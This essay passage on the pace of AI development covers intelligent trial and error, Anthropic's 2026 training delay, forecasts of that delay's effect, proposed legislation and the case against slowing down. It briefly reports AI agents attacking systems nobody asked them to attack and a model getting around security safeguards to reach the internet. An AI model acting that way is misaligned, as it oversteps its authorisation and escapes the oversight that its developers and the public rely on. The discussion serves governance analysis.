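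Collingridge wanted people to be able to act on a change of mind, but making a technology easy to control also helps those who change their minds for bad reasons. His veto for affected groups would make withdrawals made for bad reasons harder, but it would also let GPT-4o's most attached users keep a model that was harming other people. A more modest safeguard would let an organisation suspend a dangerous model at once, but require it to give its reasons and hear the people affected before making the withdrawal permanent. In August 2025 OpenAI heard from its users only after it had removed GPT-4o. On 27 February Hegseth announced that his decision on Anthropic was final, three days before the date on Michael's memo justifying it.

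## Anthropic's 2026 training delay and the time needed to learn

An organisation can withdraw a harmful AI model only after someone has noticed the harm. If developers keep releasing new models before anyone has finished evaluating the old ones, the power to withdraw them is much less useful. Many AI researchers think this is already happening, and in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model partly for that reason.

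Their claim about speed is separate from their claims about harm. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that most of the remaining disagreement about AI risk is really about speed. Many people who aren't very worried expect extremely capable AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the real world. If they are right, people can correct mistakes along the way.

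### Intelligent trial and error

An older rule in technology assessment is to introduce a technology no faster than people can learn from its errors. Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse developed the idea in *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), a study of how the United States regulated dangerous technologies such as nuclear power and toxic chemicals. Woodhouse and Collingridge later wrote about it together under the name "intelligent trial and error".

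In ordinary trial and error, people try something, see what goes wrong, change it and try again. *More Intelligent Trial and Error* (2014), a student's blog post on Woodhouse's work, points out that this may be too slow and that some errors are too serious to make even once. Intelligent trial and error therefore adds precautions. People start with strict limits, test for the worst dangers first, actively look for problems, and relax or tighten the limits as they learn. Biologists did roughly this with recombinant DNA in the 1970s.

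The safe speed under this rule depends on how quickly a country finds errors. A country that finds them within a month can safely move faster than one that takes three years, so people can follow the rule either by slowing the technology down or by learning faster.

### Nine versions before the first correction

Suppose the benefits office takes three years to find and correct a serious error in its claims system, and the supplier replaces the system every four months. The office will have used nine versions by the time it makes its first correction. If the supplier replaced the system every three years, the office would have used one.

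Halving the correction time to 18 months would reduce the number of versions released in that period from nine to four and a half. Making the supplier release new versions half as often would have the same effect.

Legislatures also move slowly. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to pass, according to *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the European think tank CFG. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

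### When trial and error stops working

The number of versions alone may not matter. If all nine wrongly refuse people with the same illness, the office does the same three years of harm as it would with a single version, and the correction is just as useful when it comes. Frequent replacement makes things worse when each version goes wrong in a different way.

Suppose two people with a rare illness claim benefits each month, and a reviewer needs to see 24 of their cases, a year's worth, to be confident that the system treats them unfairly. If each version of the system lasts only four months, it produces eight cases, so nobody will have enough evidence against any one version. Trial and error then no longer works for this fault, although it still works for wrongful refusals that lead to hundreds of appeals within weeks.

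It can also fail if the people harmed lose influence while they gather evidence. In the earlier example, claimants' yearly chance of winning a reversal started at 0.5 and halved each year, which left a 29% chance that they never won. That example assumed they knew about the error from the start. If they took one year to discover it, the chance that they never won would be 58%. If they took three years, their yearly chance of winning would have fallen to about 0.06 before they began to complain, and the chance that they never won would be 88%.

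Finally, an error may do so much damage that people cannot recover from it. In all three cases, speed creates a different kind of problem, because learning later cannot make up for failing to learn in time. In most other cases, speed only makes the existing problem worse, which is a reason to follow the older rule more strictly.

The office could also protect itself simply by skipping some versions. It has no competitors, so it could keep one version for three years and do without the improvements. It would need a contract that stopped the supplier from withdrawing that version, as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. But this would not protect anyone from a model that did damage before its developer released it.

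### What Anthropic announced

That was one of the dangers that worried Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The economic damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could hijack computers across the whole internet.

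Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners called for in 2023 would have made little sense, because companies would not have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently by themselves or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

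This is a good reason to think a delay is more useful now than it was in 2023. But this reasoning depends on lessons from today's models applying to much more capable ones, and Amodei's own comparison shows how quickly such lessons can go out of date as models change.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from developing more capable models to projects such as alignment.

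Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had delayed training its own most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet.

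Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, such as moving so many researchers. Independent evaluators working inside the company could help settle such questions, and Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay, that Anthropic has begun working with some.

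### Six weeks, or two to three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the delay into its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the model, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. Its researchers can keep testing ideas in smaller experiments, and when pretraining starts in January it can presumably use whatever they have discovered since November, which would make up for most of the lost time.

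A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model.

| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are also medians from the AI Futures Project, and they are very uncertain. The lower row shows the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require, which Lifland generously assumes begins in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model,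 which is only slightly worse. Even 126 days is about a third of the shortest extension that Amodei hoped for in September.

Forecasts like these depend heavily on their assumptions. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures model to allow for research whose real value is hard to measure. The forecast date for AI that outperforms top experts is February 2029 if AI gets better at judging that value only slowly, and June 2027 if it improves at this as fast as it does at easier tasks. Changing this one assumption moves the date by 20 months, so a figure of two to three days is best read as "hardly any delay".

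The delay may still be more useful than this suggests. If 100 people work on safety for six weeks, they do about 12 person-years of work. Under the rule of intelligent trial and error, faster learning counts for as much as slower development, but the forecast measures only the slowdown. It is too early to know how much they will learn.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström, who wants the car to stop, wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 would have been more accurate. His comparison is apt if the next serious error could be the last, but it doesn't fit the errors of a claims system, which people can survive and learn from.

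### Speed limits in law

Anthropic can end its experiment whenever it likes, but a law would bind both it and its American competitors. On 19 November three members of the House of Representatives, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

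The sponsors have since released a discussion draft that would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts the draft among the strongest AI proposals that Congress has seen. But most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, enough time for a supplier that releases a version every four months to release at least four. If Congress passed the act on 1 January 2027 and the growth limits were among the delayed measures, they would begin in July 2028, a year after the AI Futures Project's median date for AI that outperforms top experts.

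Congress would also have to decide what to limit, since nobody can directly measure the speed of AI progress. Amodei would block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Lifland's group would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is probably easier to check, but it would restrict harmless research as well as dangerous research.

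annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, comes closest to intelligent trial and error. Before using a new model internally for anything except safety testing, a company would file a digital fingerprint of it with an auditor and wait. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because problems such as misbehaviour by large groups of agents take longer to find in more capable models. The speed limit would then depend on how long people need to discover errors. However, 90 days would still be too short to reveal the unfair treatment of people with a rare illness, which shows up only in use.

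### The case against slowing down

Delay also harms people. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose advanced AI would lead to treatments that saved a million lives a year. A 126-day delay would then mean about 345,000 more deaths. It would still save more lives than were lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 24,000. But it would be very hard to justify as a way to prevent mistakes in benefit claims, especially when the office could keep using its old version.

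wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, fears that a pause could become permanent. Progress depends on huge investments, and investors who left during a pause might not return. This is a reasonable worry about stopping for years, though a 14-day wait gives investors little reason to leave.

Rivals are a more immediate problem. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together. Competition is also why Kulveit and colleagues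 regard limits as stopgaps.

If only one company slows down, little will change for the benefits office, because other suppliers will keep releasing new versions. Anthropic may learn more about its own models, but society will gain almost no extra time to learn.

Critics of Amodei draw different conclusions from this. Lifland's group thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China will last. It therefore argues that the United States should pause research now to show China that it is serious, and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises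 much of Amodei's essay but agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

The last objection is that people learn about a technology mostly by using it. Amodei's complaint about a pause in 2023 was partly of this kind, and ronbodkin cites an argument that outside programming, most of the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. Nobody could have discovered in a laboratory how towns would spread once people had cars. Similarly, a government that kept AI out of use until it was sure of the effects would never allow it to be used.

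But this is an argument for using AI, and people can learn more by using each version for longer than by replacing it quickly. In the example of the rare illness, three versions used for four months each gave the reviewer eight cases per version, too few to judge any of them. An office that kept one version for the whole year would have all 24 cases to judge it by.
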